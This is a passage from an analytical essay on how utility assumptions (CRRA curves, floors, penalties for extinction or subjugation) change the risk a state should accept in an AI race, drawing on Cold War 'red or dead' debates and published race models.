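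Suppose the floor is 1,000 people, on the assumption that a smaller population would die out anyway. A 10% chance of falling from 8 billion to the floor is as bad as the certain death of 80% of humanity. If the floor is a single person, a 10% chance of falling to it is as bad as the certain death of 90%. As with log utility of consumption, the choice of floor matters fairly little.

The square root of N needs no floor, since the square root of zero is zero. Under this function, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as the certain death of 19% of people. The square root and the log are CRRA functions of population, with γ equal to 0.5 and 1 respectively.

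Both curves also reduce the value of very large populations. Under log N, growing from 8 billion people to 8 trillion adds only as much value as growing from 8 million to 8 billion. The total view takes extinction seriously because an enormous number of people might live later. A modeller who adopts the log to take extinction more seriously therefore gives up most of that reason.

### Does a shared risk deserve more aversion?

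Growiec and Prettner cite the economists Robson and Samuelson (2010) for the claim that we should be more averse to shared risks than to risks that strike people independently. Robson and Samuelson study how evolution could have shaped preferences, and an example with two kinds of animal illustrates the reasoning behind such results.

Each animal of the first kind has one surviving offspring or three, with equal chances and independently of the others. A large population averages two per animal, so it doubles every generation and grows about a million-fold in 20 generations. Animals of the second kind face the same odds, but each generation a single event, perhaps a drought, decides the outcome for all of them. Over 20 generations, their population typically triples in ten and stays the same size in the other ten, so it grows 3^10-fold, or about 59,000-fold.

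Each individual faces the same odds in both groups, but the group whose members gamble separately almost always outgrows the group whose members share one gamble. Natural selection should therefore favour animals that avoid shared gambles more strongly than private ones. Under a shared gamble, typical growth depends on the average log of the number of offspring. If the bad outcome were no offspring, its log would be minus infinity, and a lineage that kept taking the gamble would be certain to die out eventually.

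The evolutionary result explains why people might dislike shared risks, but it doesn't show that they are right to, because it doesn't settle how to value population. The expected population after 20 generations is the same in both groups, though the second group's average depends on a few very lucky runs. Anyone who values population in proportion to its size should therefore be indifferent between the groups, while anyone who values it by its logarithm should prefer the first.

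One argument against extra aversion to extinction is that it can raise everyone's risk of death. A planner who counts extinction as twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths would choose the certain death of a random 19% of people over a 10% chance of extinction, raising each person's chance of dying from 10% to 19%. If people cared only about their own survival, they would all object. The extra aversion makes sense only if something else is at stake, such as later generations or the survival of the projects and cultures that people belong to.

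Equality also favours the shared risk. Bostrom made this point in his reply about killing 97% of people, noting that a lottery gives everyone the same chance but leaves very unequal outcomes. Under extinction, everyone meets the same fate. People who object to some dying so that others can prosper may therefore find a shared gamble less objectionable than a certain sacrifice, even if the gamble is worse for humanity's future.

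Jones's second model shows how much an extra penalty for extinction would change the cutoffs. With γ = 2, welfare per person without AI is 325 and extinction scores zero. To make extinction k times as bad as the individual deaths combined, the modeller can score it at −325 × (k − 1) instead of zero. The table gives the resulting cutoffs for 10% growth.

| Extinction compared with the same number of separate deaths | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the mortality |
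|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 4.9% | 29% |
| Twice as bad | 2.5% | 17% |
| 10 times as bad | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 100 times as bad | 0.05% | 0.4% |

A planner who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, and who expects AI to halve mortality, accepts a risk of 3.9%. That is close to the 4.9% accepted by a planner who thinks the two are equally bad and expects AI only to speed up growth.

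## Does total subjugation rank above or below death?

The CRRA formula gives subjugation a score once a modeller specifies the subjects' consumption. Suppose a victorious rival leaves each subject 1% of what the average American consumes today, or $400 a year. Death stays at zero and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so life today scores 6. Under log utility, the subject's life scores 6 + log 0.01, or +1.4, which is better than death. With γ = 2, it scores 7 − 1/0.01, or −93, which is about fifteen times as far below death as life today is above it.

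The ranking flips even though no one has made a judgement about how bad subjugation is. The modeller has supplied only an attitude to income gambles and a value of life fitted to people on $40,000 a year. The flip happens very close to log utility (γ = 1), because break-even consumption rises past 1% of today's level when γ is about 1.11. Subjugation therefore scores +0.15 with γ = 1.1, which is above death, and −1.6 with γ = 1.2, which is below it.

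The table gives the score of a subject's life at other levels of consumption. Death scores 0 and life today scores 6 in every column.

| Subject's consumption, as a multiple of today's | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 | −12 | −93 | −4,993.5 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 1.7 | −3 | −43.5 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.5 |

The columns differ only for very poor subjects. At half of today's consumption, subjugation ranks well above death and not far below present life in every column.

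With γ = 2, a score of −93 implies that a person should choose certain death over a gamble with a 93% chance of an ordinary American life and a 7% chance of life on $400 a year. They should also prefer dying today to spending eight months on $400 a year and then living normally for more than nine years. With γ = 3, dying today is better than living ten more years if five days of them are spent in that poverty. Hardly anyone would choose this way, which casts doubt on the large negative numbers. But this doesn't put subjugation above death, because the formula counts only the poverty that comes with subjugation.

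### Ways to place it

The simplest method is to score subjugation by consumption alone. A rival might provide well for its subjects. With γ = 2, a subject with ten times today's consumption scores 6.9, and no free person can score above 7, however rich. This method therefore treats conquest by a generous rival as almost no loss.

A modeller can instead count the share of future resources that the losers have lost. Suppose AI would have raised their consumption a thousandfold, and the rival leaves them 1% of that. They then consume ten times as much as today, which scores 6.9 with γ = 2. But if the modeller sets the whole prize to 1, as is common in models of races, and enters the 1% share into the same formula, the score is −93, even though the losers consume the same amount. The second score is wrong because the constant of 7 is only correct when today's consumption is the unit. With the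 prize as the unit, the constant would have to be 7,000.

Shares can still be the right measure if what matters is a people's long-term potential. Growiec and Prettner, who count permanent disempowerment as doom, follow the philosopher Toby Ord in defining existential risk as a threat to humanity's long-term potential. If value is proportional to the resources a people controls, losing 99% of them is 99% as bad as extinction, and subjugation always ranks just above extinction. This measure leaves out whether the survivors' lives are any good. It also applies less well to a rival state's victory than to an AI takeover, because the rival's citizens are human too and may keep most of the potential that the losers have lost.

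The third method puts a floor at the value of death, so that no life can score below zero. This changes nothing here under log utility, but with γ = 2 it raises the score from −93 to 0. The philosopher Jefferson McMahan gives a reason for such a floor in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986). He argues that someone who would rather die than live under Soviet rule could still choose death after a Soviet victory, whereas a nuclear war would override the wishes of everyone who would rather live. If people can choose death at any time, subjugation can't be much worse for them than death.

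The argument works only if people can always choose to die, and a rival with complete control could prevent that. It also assumes that people stay alive only for their own sake. A parent might endure a life that is bad for them because their children depend on them, and the floor would then assign 0 to a life that should score below 0. And once subjugation and extinction both score 0, the modeller is indifferent between a harsh occupation and everyone's death, and a thousand generations of subjects add up to the same total as no generations.

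The remaining option treats subjugation as a separate state with its own value. Because political freedom is not consumption, the modeller scores the subjects' consumption and then subtracts an amount F for the loss of any say over their lives. A subject on today's consumption scores 3 if F is 3, and −2 if F is 8. The ranking also depends on risk aversion. With γ = 2 the consumption part can't exceed 7, so an F of 8 puts subjugation below death however rich the subjects are. Under log utility with the same F, subjugation ranks above death once subjects consume more than about 7.4 times as much as people do today.

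Subtracting a penalty for lost freedom from each utility score is safer than multiplying the score by a fraction, because multiplying raises negative scores. If every score is multiplied by 0.7, to represent a 30% loss in the value of life, a score of 6 falls to a reasonable 4.2, but a starving person's score rises from −93 to −65, as if losing their freedom had made them better off.

This method omits nothing in principle, but it requires an estimate of F. One option is to ask people what they would give up to avoid the state, as health researchers have done for decades with illnesses.

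### How health researchers score lives worse than death

Health economists use a scale on which being dead is 0 and full health is 1 to compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it. In the time trade-off method, an interviewer describes a state of health that would last ten years and asks how many years of full health would be equally good. A person who answers "six years" gives the state a value of 0.6.

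For some states, people say that they would rather die at once. The interviewer then changes the question. The choice is now between immediate death and a ten-year life that starts with some time in the bad state and ends with x years of full health. When the person finds the two equally good, the good years exactly make up for the bad ones, and the value of the state is

−x / (10 − x)

If a person needs five good years to make up for five bad ones, the state scores −1. If they need nine good years to make up for one bad year, it scores −9. If they won't accept even a short spell in the state, the score falls towards minus infinity, as CRRA utility does at very low consumption.

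The lowest value that can be recorded then depends on the smallest unit of time the interviewer offers. It is −39 for a unit of three months, −119 for one month and −3,649 for one day. A handful of respondents could dominate the average with such values, so the best-known British study, which Paul Dolan published in 1997 from interviews with about 3,000 people, replaced −x/(10 − x) with −x/10. This puts a floor of −1 on utility, chosen for statistical convenience.

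Dolan's study valued 243 health states described by the EQ-5D questionnaire. In the worst, valued at −0.594, a person is confined to bed, cannot wash or dress, cannot carry on usual activities, and has extreme pain and extreme anxiety or depression. In 2018, Nancy Devlin and colleagues published English values for a newer version of the questionnaire, in which the worst state scored −0.285. Part of the difference comes from the wording, since the new worst state involves being unable to walk rather than confined to bed. Another part comes from a new design, in which ten years of full health come before the bad state and the respondent can trade them away to avoid it. That design also has a lower limit of −1.

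If full health corresponds to the 6 of present life, then the worst states in the two studies score about −3.6 and −1.7, and the floor of −1 becomes −6. CRRA utility assigns −93 to subjugation on $400 a year, which is more than fifteen times as far below zero as that floor. This doesn't refute −93, because the floor would have hidden such an answer. But to give −93 in the version of the question without a floor, a respondent would have to prefer immediate death to about seven months in the bad state followed by more than nine good years. The average answers in these surveys are far from that, even for extreme pain.

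Answers also depend on who is asked. Emily Rubin and colleagues reported in 2016 that about two thirds of 180 seriously ill hospital patients rated life with incontinence, or on a breathing machine, as equal to or worse than death. People living in dreadful conditions often rate them better than people who only imagine them. In a 2011 survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, 47 of 65 said they were happy. Fewer than half of the people contacted ended up in that sample, and happier people may have been more willing to answer, so the true share could be lower.

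These studies show that people can rank some lives below death and put finite numbers on them, but they don't provide an F for subjugation. Unlike illness, subjugation puts people at the mercy of someone who could treat them differently, and many may mind that more than the material hardship. Adaptation is also a harder problem in the political case. If subjects of a rival report that they are content, a health researcher would probably believe them, but a ruler with complete control could also have shaped what they want or what they dare to report.

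The questions also concern the respondent's own life and death. Respondents do not choose between a bad life for a whole people and the end of that people, which is the choice Cold War writers argued about.

### Russell, Hook and the ranking of Soviet rule

The opposing slogans in this argument were "better red than dead" and "better dead than red". Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and campaigner for nuclear disarmament, wrote in 1958 that if the only alternatives left were Communist domination and human extinction, domination would be the lesser evil. In 1945 he had written that he would prefer all the chaos of an atomic war to universal rule by a government with the evil characteristics of the Nazis.

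Critics treated this as a reversal, and a US Senate committee hinted that old age was the cause. Russell (1961) replies in *Has Man a Future?* that America alone had the atomic bomb in 1948, while by 1959 both sides had the hydrogen bomb. His two statements fit a single ranking if we leave aside the difference between Nazi and Communist rule. An atomic war that leaves survivors is best, world domination by a tyranny is second, and extinction is worst. Russell had changed his estimate of which outcome a war would produce.

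The American philosopher Sidney Hook opposed Russell in a 1958 debate in *The New Leader*. His main reply is to reject the terms of the comparison. In *The Cold War and the West*, Hook (1962) denies that a nuclear war would probably destroy mankind, and he expects no such war if the West is ready to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He calls it absurd to limit the alternatives to war or surrender, since the balance of terror was a third possibility. He also argues that surrender would not guarantee survival. A Communist world could split, and China and the Soviet Union might fight each other with nuclear weapons, so the West could end up both "Red and Dead".

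Hook and Russell were mostly ranking different pairs of outcomes. Russell compared domination with extinction, and Hook compared it with a war that humanity would survive. Someone could accept both rankings and still disagree with either Hook or Russell about whether humanity would survive the war.

But Hook does have an argument about the ranking itself. If survival on any terms is what counts, he argues, it makes no difference whether a war is just, and the people who died resisting Hitler died for nothing. Hook writes that they could ask why they were expected to die fighting evils that others find tolerable to live under. He is describing a kind of value that isn't measured by how well the survivors live, so a model that scores only consumption and length of life can't represent it. A modeller who shares Hook's view would have to include it in F.

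McMahan considers a similar argument, that people willing to risk death for their country should all be willing to risk nuclear destruction together. He replies that a soldier who accepts death usually assumes that others will live on, and that assumption fails if the risk is that everyone dies. Each person's willingness to risk their own life therefore doesn't imply that everyone should be willing to risk everyone's. This seems right about extinction. It has less force against Hook, who anticipated the point that those who fought Hitler expected the free world to survive, and answered that there was still reason to expect its survival.

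McMahan starts his case for ranking domination above nuclear war by asking whose interests count. He considers a personal preference for being red or dead an absurdly narrow basis for policy. A judgment about one's own country is still too narrow, he argues, because it leaves out other countries and future generations. On the CRRA scale, this choice can change the ranking. Suppose γ is 2, the subjects live on 1% of today's consumption, and everyone else lives on ten times today's. If the subjects are 5% of humanity, their own score is −93 but the average is about +1.9, so an impartial planner prefers their subjugation to extinction. If they are more than about 7% of humanity, the average is negative and the planner prefers extinction.

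McMahan thinks most people in the West would probably find life under Soviet rule worth living, because most people who already lived under it did. He adds that survivors of a nuclear war would not keep their freedom either, citing the historian Michael Howard, who expected any government that emerged afterwards to be authoritarian. For many people in poor countries under repressive governments, he argues, Soviet domination might have been no worse than the life they had.

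### A shared ranking with opposite conclusions

People who agreed that domination is the lesser disaster still disagreed about policy. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1980 that a superpower had to choose between a smaller risk of nuclear war and a greater risk of domination by its rival, the lesser disaster. He thought that neither expected utility nor the maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst outcome, could plausibly handle this choice. Under the Disaster Avoidance Principle he proposed, people who can rank the probabilities and the harms but can't put reliable numbers on them should choose the option with the lowest probability of any disaster. On that basis he concluded that nuclear deterrence was permissible.

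McMahan used the same ranking to argue that the United States should give up nuclear weapons and rely on non-nuclear defence. Under his principle, people should accept a higher risk of domination in exchange for a lower risk of nuclear war, the much greater disaster, as long as the first risk doesn't rise significantly more than the second falls. He added that the worse nuclear war is compared with domination, the larger the rise people should accept.

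Kavka's principle and expected utility can favour different policies. Suppose, with hypothetical probabilities, that deterrence carries a 10% chance of war and a 2% chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 1% chance of war and a 20% chance of domination. The total chance of disaster is 12% under deterrence and 21% under disarmament, so Kavka's principle favours deterrence. If the harms can be given numbers, expected utility favours disarmament when war is more than twice as bad as domination. In terms of utility floors, Kavka's principle gives both disasters the same score, so his agreement that war is worse does not affect the choice.

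McMahan also doubts that the principle can be applied at all. Suppose the chance of domination were 5% under deterrence and 11% under disarmament, and the chances of war stayed the same. The four probabilities would still be in the same order, but the total chance of war or domination would be 15% under deterrence and 12% under disarmament, so the principle would favour disarmament. Someone who knows only the order, as in the situation Kavka describes, can't tell which of these cases they are in.

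### Descendants and the chance of recovery

McMahan's most distinctive premise is that the existence of future generations matters far more than their freedom from Soviet rule. Unlike extinction, subjugation leaves many descendants. If their lives are worth living, even modest positive scores add up to a very large total over enough generations, so subjugation ranks far above extinction.

If the descendants' lives score below zero, multiplying by their number makes subjugation worse. When the subjects live on 1% of today's consumption, each additional generation is a gain under log utility but a loss with γ = 2. A planner with γ = 2 who counts every future person would therefore rank subjugation further below extinction the longer the subject people survived.

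Subjugation also leaves people who might one day be free. Suppose that freedom restores a life that scores 6, and that the planner uses Jones's effective discount rate of 2%. With γ = 2 and subjects on a tenth of today's consumption, who score −3, a 1% chance of liberation each year makes subjugation as good as extinction. For subjects on 1% of today's consumption, who score −93, the chance would have to be 31% a year, an average wait of about three years. With a discount rate of 0.2%, the chance for the same subjects would have to be 3.1% a year.

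Hook doubts that any such chance would exist. Resistance to Hitler could hope for help because other countries were still free or still fighting him. A Communist dictatorship would run its own underground to destroy the real one. With a monopoly of nuclear weapons, it could also threaten to annihilate any community that sheltered resisters, and people would then hand the resisters over for the same reason they had disarmed. If subjugation means complete and lasting control, this objection is nearly true by definition, and a modeller who adds a large chance of recovery is modelling a milder outcome.

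Russell thought that scientific civilisation could not survive for long unless a single authority held all the major weapons and could put down any rebellion within days. He wanted nations to create that authority by agreement, with protections for their autonomy, but a conqueror would also meet the military condition. The power that makes liberation unlikely might also prevent the next great war, which counts in favour of subjugation if the subjects' lives are worth living.

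The case for ranking subjugation below extinction is therefore strongest when control is permanent, nobody can escape even by dying, and life is bad enough that the subjects would wish not to have been born. McMahan's appeal to choice does not apply under those conditions, and more descendants make the outcome worse. The case is much weaker when subjects are poor or unfree but mostly glad to be alive, as people under harsh governments have often been.

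A single score for subjugation must average over such cases, and the average can mislead. Suppose a modeller gives a 90% chance to a tolerable subjugation that scores 4 and a 10% chance to a terrible one that scores −50. The expected score is −1.4, below death, even though the subjects would most likely be glad to have survived. If the terrible case scored −30 instead, the expected score would be +0.6, above death.

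Extinction may also score below zero, if it is worse than the same number of separate deaths. With γ = 2 and subjects living on 1% of today's consumption, subjugation scores −93, so it is the better outcome only if extinction is more than 16.5 times as bad as those separate deaths. Under log utility, subjugation scores +1.4 and is better than extinction even without this penalty.

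## How can the same race come out as required or forbidden?

In this example of a race, every probability is fixed and only the scores of subjugation and extinction change. If the state holds back, it has a 90% chance of ten times today's consumption and a 10% chance that the rival cheats and subjugates it. If it races, it causes extinction with probability x. If everyone survives the race, the state has a 95% chance of winning and getting a hundred times today's consumption, and a 5% chance of losing and being subjugated. The extinction cutoff is the largest x at which the state should still race.

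A year of life at today's consumption is again worth six years of consumption, and death scores 0. With γ = 2, ten times today's consumption scores 6.9 and a hundred times scores 6.99. If the rival leaves its subjects half of today's consumption, which scores 5, the two totals are

restraint: 0.9 × 6.9 + 0.1 × 5 = 6.71

racing, if everyone survives: 0.95 × 6.99 + 0.05 × 5 = 6.89

Extinction scores 0, so racing is worth (1 − x) × 6.89 overall, which equals 6.71 when x is 2.6%. The table gives the same calculation for other scores and values of γ.

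| How the modeller scores the bad outcomes | γ = 1 (log) | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects consume 1% of today's level | 25% | 20% | any risk | any risk |
| Subjugation is as good as death | 26% | 11% | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| Subjects consume half of today's level | 23% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Subjects consume as much as today | 22% | 6.2% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Half of today's level, and extinction scores −600 | 0.4% | 0.09% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

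Suppose the state's advisers put the extinction risk of racing at 10%. With γ = 2, the state must race if subjects would live on $400 a year, which is 1% of today's consumption. It must hold back if the modeller instead sets a floor at the score of death (the second row). Under log utility, it should race in the first four rows. In the last row, it should hold back for any γ.

At today's standard of living, a score of −600 makes extinction about a hundred times as bad as the same number of separate deaths. Making the score ten times as negative, −6,000, lowers the cutoff for γ = 2 about tenfold, to 0.003%. As the score falls towards minus infinity, the cutoff approaches zero and the race is forbidden.

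### Which term decides each case

If everyone survives, racing has two advantages over restraint. Nine times in ten it turns a tenfold gain into a hundredfold one, and it cuts the chance of subjugation from 10% to 5%. Together they are worth

0.9 × [u(100) − u(10)] + 0.05 × [u(100) − U(subjugation)]

With γ = 2, the extra riches are worth only 0.08, because the utility of ten times today's consumption is close to the ceiling of 7. Avoiding subjugation is worth 5.0 if subjects live on 1% of today's consumption, 0.35 if subjugation is no better or worse than death, 0.10 if they live on half of today's consumption and 0.05 if they live as people do today. Nearly all of the reason to race in the first case is to avoid poverty under the rival, while in the last case most of it is to gain the extra riches.

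The $400 case also makes extinction a small loss. A life on $400 a year scores −93, so restraint scores 6.21 − 9.3 = −3.09, which is worse than certain extinction. Racing scores only 1.99 even if everyone survives, so extinction would lower its score very little. With γ = 3, surviving the race scores about −244 because of the 5% chance of losing it, so the model rates a race that is certain to kill everyone above one that everyone survives.

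In this range, small changes in how poor the subjects would be greatly change the risk the state accepts. With γ = 2, it accepts any risk if subjects would have less than $579 a year. It accepts a risk of up to 57% if they would have $800 a year, 18% at $2,000, and 9% at $4,000. A modeller would have to forecast, to within a few hundred dollars a year, what subjects would have under a conqueror's economic policy to know which of these limits applies.

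Under log utility, the extra riches are worth 2.07 and avoiding subjugation is worth at most 0.53. Because the riches always count for more, the first four cutoffs stay between 22% and 26%. If victory gave the same tenfold gain as restraint, instead of a hundredfold gain, the log-utility cutoffs would be between 1.4% and 5%, depending on the score given to subjugation.

When γ is 2, the score of victory matters as much as the scores of the disasters. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues that even a controlled superintelligence would concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it, and would probably undermine liberal democracy in the winning state. If subjects would live on half of today's consumption, lowering the score of victory by 0.19, about 3% of the value of a life today, is enough to make racing worse than restraint, even if racing carries no risk of extinction. Under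 log utility, the score would have to fall by about 2.5.

The race above also favors restraint by assuming it carries no risk of extinction. Suppose a rival who cheats has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI and killing everyone. Restraint then carries a 1% risk of extinction. With subjects at half of today's consumption and γ = 2, the cutoff rises from 2.6% to 3.3% if extinction scores 0, and from 0.03% to 1.03% if it scores −600. Lowering the score further can't push the cutoff below 1%, the risk from restraint itself.

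### What published race models assume about losing

Roussel and colleagues study two states that can each race or pause. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, studies any number of rivals, each choosing how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when each of two rivals would deploy an AI that might destroy both. Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, adds a rival to Jones's model of how long to use a dangerous AI. Of these four, only Currie uses CRRA utility.

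| Model | Winning | Losing | Catastrophe | CRRA utility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roussel and colleagues | 1 | 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1 | −C, where C can exceed 1 | No |
| Polborn | π, which differs between players | 0 | −1 | No |
| Tan | the AI's value, less the loser's share and the cost of investment | a share of the AI's value, assumed to be close to zero | −D for both sides | No, players are risk-neutral |
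| Currie, first model | utility of the winner's consumption | utility of a fraction 1 − b of that consumption | 0 | Yes, with a constant ū |

In the first three models, losing is never worse than catastrophe, so they cannot reproduce the $400 case with γ = 2, in which the state races at any risk because it prefers catastrophe to losing. They can still support racing for other reasons.

### Turning the scores into a race or a pause

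In Roussel and colleagues' model, a side that races has a 15% chance of losing control if it wins, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A side that pauses develops the technology more slowly but without that risk. Suppose the two sides are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and the parameter for technological uncertainty is 0.1. A side wins half the time if both pause, and 82% of the time if it races while the other pauses.

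If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), where C is the disutility of uncontrolled AI. Racing is then better only if C is below 1.6. If the rival races, the state should race too unless C is above 8.9. This threshold is much higher because a rival racing alone still wins 82% of the time, so pausing only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 12%.

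So both sides race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each side wants to do whatever the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of trust. *The Selfish Moratorium*, their essay explaining the model to a general audience, says that the usual case for racing rests on an unstated assumption that losing control is less bad than supremacy is good. It adds that current investment suggests the major powers still believe this.

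CRRA utility can give a value for C if the scores are rescaled so that victory is 1 and subjugation is 0. Rescaling changes no decision, because the probabilities of victory, subjugation and extinction always add up to one. C is then how far extinction scores below subjugation, divided by how far victory scores above subjugation. The table uses the scores from the worked race.

| How the modeller scores the bad outcomes | C, log utility | C, γ = 2 |
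|---|---|---|
| Subjects consume 1% of today's level | 0.15 | −0.93 |
| Subjugation is as good as death | 0 | 0 |
| Subjects consume half of today's level | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Subjects consume as much as today | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| Half of today's level, and extinction scores −600 | 114 | 304 |

Under log utility, both states race in the first four rows. With γ = 2, they race in the first two rows, and the next two are in the world of trust, where an agreement to pause would hold if each side believed the other. In the last row, each side pauses even if the other races. The negative value in the first row means losing is worse than catastrophe, which the published model does not allow.

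The result also depends on who is ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both sides make the same choice, then above C = 1.4 the leader pauses regardless of what the rival does, but the laggard races against a pausing leader unless C exceeds 3.6. With γ = 2 and subjects living on half of today's consumption, C is 2.5, so the leader pauses and the laggard races. If subjects would live as people do today, C is 6.1 and both pause.

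This model also makes a pause less attractive by assuming that one side still wins everything after both pause. In the worked race, a pause by both sides instead gives each ten times today's consumption. With γ = 2 and subjects consuming half of today's level, that share is worth 0.95 on the rescaled scale, compared with 0.5 for a pause between equals when one side eventually wins everything. Racing against a pausing rival is worth at most 0.69, so neither side would break the pause even if catastrophe were no worse than losing.

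This helps explain why Katzke and Futerman can rank a rival's victory and the loss of control equally and still recommend cooperation. On Roussel and colleagues' scale, that ranking makes C zero, and both sides race. But for Katzke and Futerman, restraint means neither side builds superintelligence and each can verify that the other has not. This avoids both threats, whereas a race adds the danger that a rival will attack the project before it is finished. States therefore prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect the other side to.

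Simple payoff tables involve similar choices without a formula. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, includes one in which each side gets 3 if neither races, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. The gaps between these payoffs match log utility exactly if consumption is ten times today's level when neither side races, a hundred times for a side that races alone and a hundredth for the other side. With γ = 2 and the same consumption levels, keeping 0 and 4 fixed, the payoff when neither races would be 3.996 instead of 3, leaving almost nothing to gain from racing alone.

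### When the least careful player sets the risk

Polborn's payoffs of −1 for catastrophe, 0 for losing and π for winning contain the same information as C, since π is 1/C. In the worked race with subjects at half of today's consumption, π is about 1 under log utility and 0.4 with γ = 2. If subjugation is as bad as death, π is infinite.

In his model, a catastrophe happens if the loosest restrictions any player chooses pass an unknown threshold. A player who is more careful than the others therefore gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any stable outcome where players do not randomise, they all choose the same restrictions, however much their values differ. The player who most wants to win determines which restrictions can be stable.

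For two players, a necessary condition for a level of restriction to last is

α × π / (4 + 2π) ≤ survival elasticity

Here α measures how decisive a technological lead is, and the survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions loosen by 1%. With α = 1, the left side of the condition is 0.08 when π is 0.4 and 0.17 when π is 1, and it approaches 0.5 as losing becomes as bad as catastrophe. With γ = 2, scoring subjugation the same as death, rather than as half of today's consumption, therefore makes the condition about six times as hard to meet.

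But α has no upper limit, so for any positive π, a sufficiently decisive lead makes every player drop all restrictions. Even players who think catastrophe is vastly worse than losing then take the maximum risk, and no plausible adjustment to the utility scale would prevent this.

Polborn reads Arthur Compton's remark about Nazi slavery as a π of 0, since on that view no victory justifies any added risk of ending mankind. He notes that Compton later accepted a risk below about three in a million. Applied to the worked race with γ = 2 and subjects on half of today's consumption, that limit would imply a score for extinction of about −60,000, some 10,000 times as bad as the separate deaths.

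### When the size of the catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model, a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. The side that deploys first gets the AI's value if the AI is safe, and both sides suffer the loss D if it isn't. Because a side that waits is just as likely to suffer D, D cancels when a state compares leading with following.

Suppose the investment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the follower gets nothing. A state then prefers leading to following if a safe AI is worth more than 10/0.8, or 12.5. Deployment has a positive expected value only if a safe AI is worth more than 262.5 when D is 1,000, or 2,512.5 when D is 10,000. The range between 12.5 and this higher threshold widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan calls it the suicide region because rational players deploy there even though they expect a loss.

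The worked race gives the same result if the rival will race anyway and brings the same risk of extinction, x. If the state holds back, it faces extinction with probability x and subjugation with probability 1 − x. If it races, the risk of extinction is the same, but it has a 95% chance of victory if extinction is avoided. As long as victory is better than subjugation, the state should race at any x below 100%, whether extinction scores 0, −600 or −600 million.

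That conclusion holds only if the two risks are equal. Suppose the rival alone brings a 10% risk of extinction, and a race between both sides brings 12%. With γ = 2 and subjects on half of today's consumption, the state should race if extinction scores above about −78 and hold back if it scores below that. With a difference of only two percentage points, the choice again depends on where extinction is placed on the scale.

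A low score for extinction can also push a state into the race. Tan considers players who each believe their own safety work is better than their rival's. If a state thinks its own AI would be safe 90% of the time and the rival's only 80%, deploying first lowers the perceived risk by ten percentage points, and the incentive to race grows in proportion to D. If both sides believe this, at least one is wrong, and the more they fear catastrophe, the more reason both have to hurry.

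Tan's players are risk-neutral, so they value a share of the prize in proportion to its size. In the example, raising the follower's share from nothing to 40% lifts the threshold for deploying first from 12.5 to 62.5, and at 50% nobody gains by being first. Under CRRA utility with γ = 2, even a 1% share of a thousandfold gain would remove most of the incentive to deploy first, because its utility is 6.9 out of a maximum of 7.

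A similar logic applies to firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Each firm expects to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

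### Scoring whole futures

A modeller can also score each possible future directly, without modelling consumption. In one 2024 simulation of a race between the United States and China, extinction scores 0 and a future led by an international project scores 1. A future after an American victory scores 0.95 on average, and one after a Chinese victory scores 0.8 if the United States raced and 0.85 if it did not. The average chance of extinction is 10% if the United States wins the race, 20% if China wins it and 15% if China develops the technology alone.

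Racing comes out slightly ahead, at 0.754 against 0.722. Almost all of the difference comes from the scores given to Chinese-led futures. If every future in which humanity survives scored 1, both options would be worth about 0.85. Raising the score of an unhurried Chinese lead from 0.85 to 0.89, with the other entries fixed, would reverse the ranking. In the simulation, advocating an international project also beats racing if the advocacy has a 20% chance of success, but not if it has a 10% chance.

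These scores put losing far above extinction, as γ = 2 does for subjects who live reasonably well. The preference for racing in this case comes from small differences between good futures, combined with the assumption that neither option is much safer than the other, rather than from a horror of subjugation.

### A race with CRRA utility

Currie's first model applies Jones's utility scale and rates to two teams, so each unit of AI use adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% risk of extinction. The team that uses more AI, counting any initial lead, wins, and the loser gets a fraction 1 − b of the winner's consumption.

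Currie bases his estimate of b on the aftermath of the Second World War. By 1980 Japan's output per person was about 77% of America's, which suggests a b of 0.2 to 0.3. But Japan recovered from its defeat and governed itself, which is a much milder outcome than complete and lasting control.

The leading team raises its AI use until the other team would rather lose than overtake it. Suppose the follower must use 1.8 units more than the leader to win, which adds about 1.8% to the risk of extinction. Under log utility with b at 0.3, winning instead of losing adds −log(0.7), or 0.36, to the follower's utility. The follower therefore gives up once life is worth 0.36/0.018, or 20 years of consumption, while Jones's planner stops once it is worth ten years.

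Reaching 20 takes 140 units of AI use, with a 25% chance of survival, whereas the planner uses 40 units and has a 67% chance. The draft prints these chances as 0.25% and 0.67%, but its formulas give 25% and 67%. The next table applies Currie's equations to other values of b.

| Share of consumption the loser gives up, b | Chance of survival, log utility | Chance of survival, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
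| 20% | 52% | 93% |
| 30% | 25% | 88% |
| 50% | 4% | 81% |
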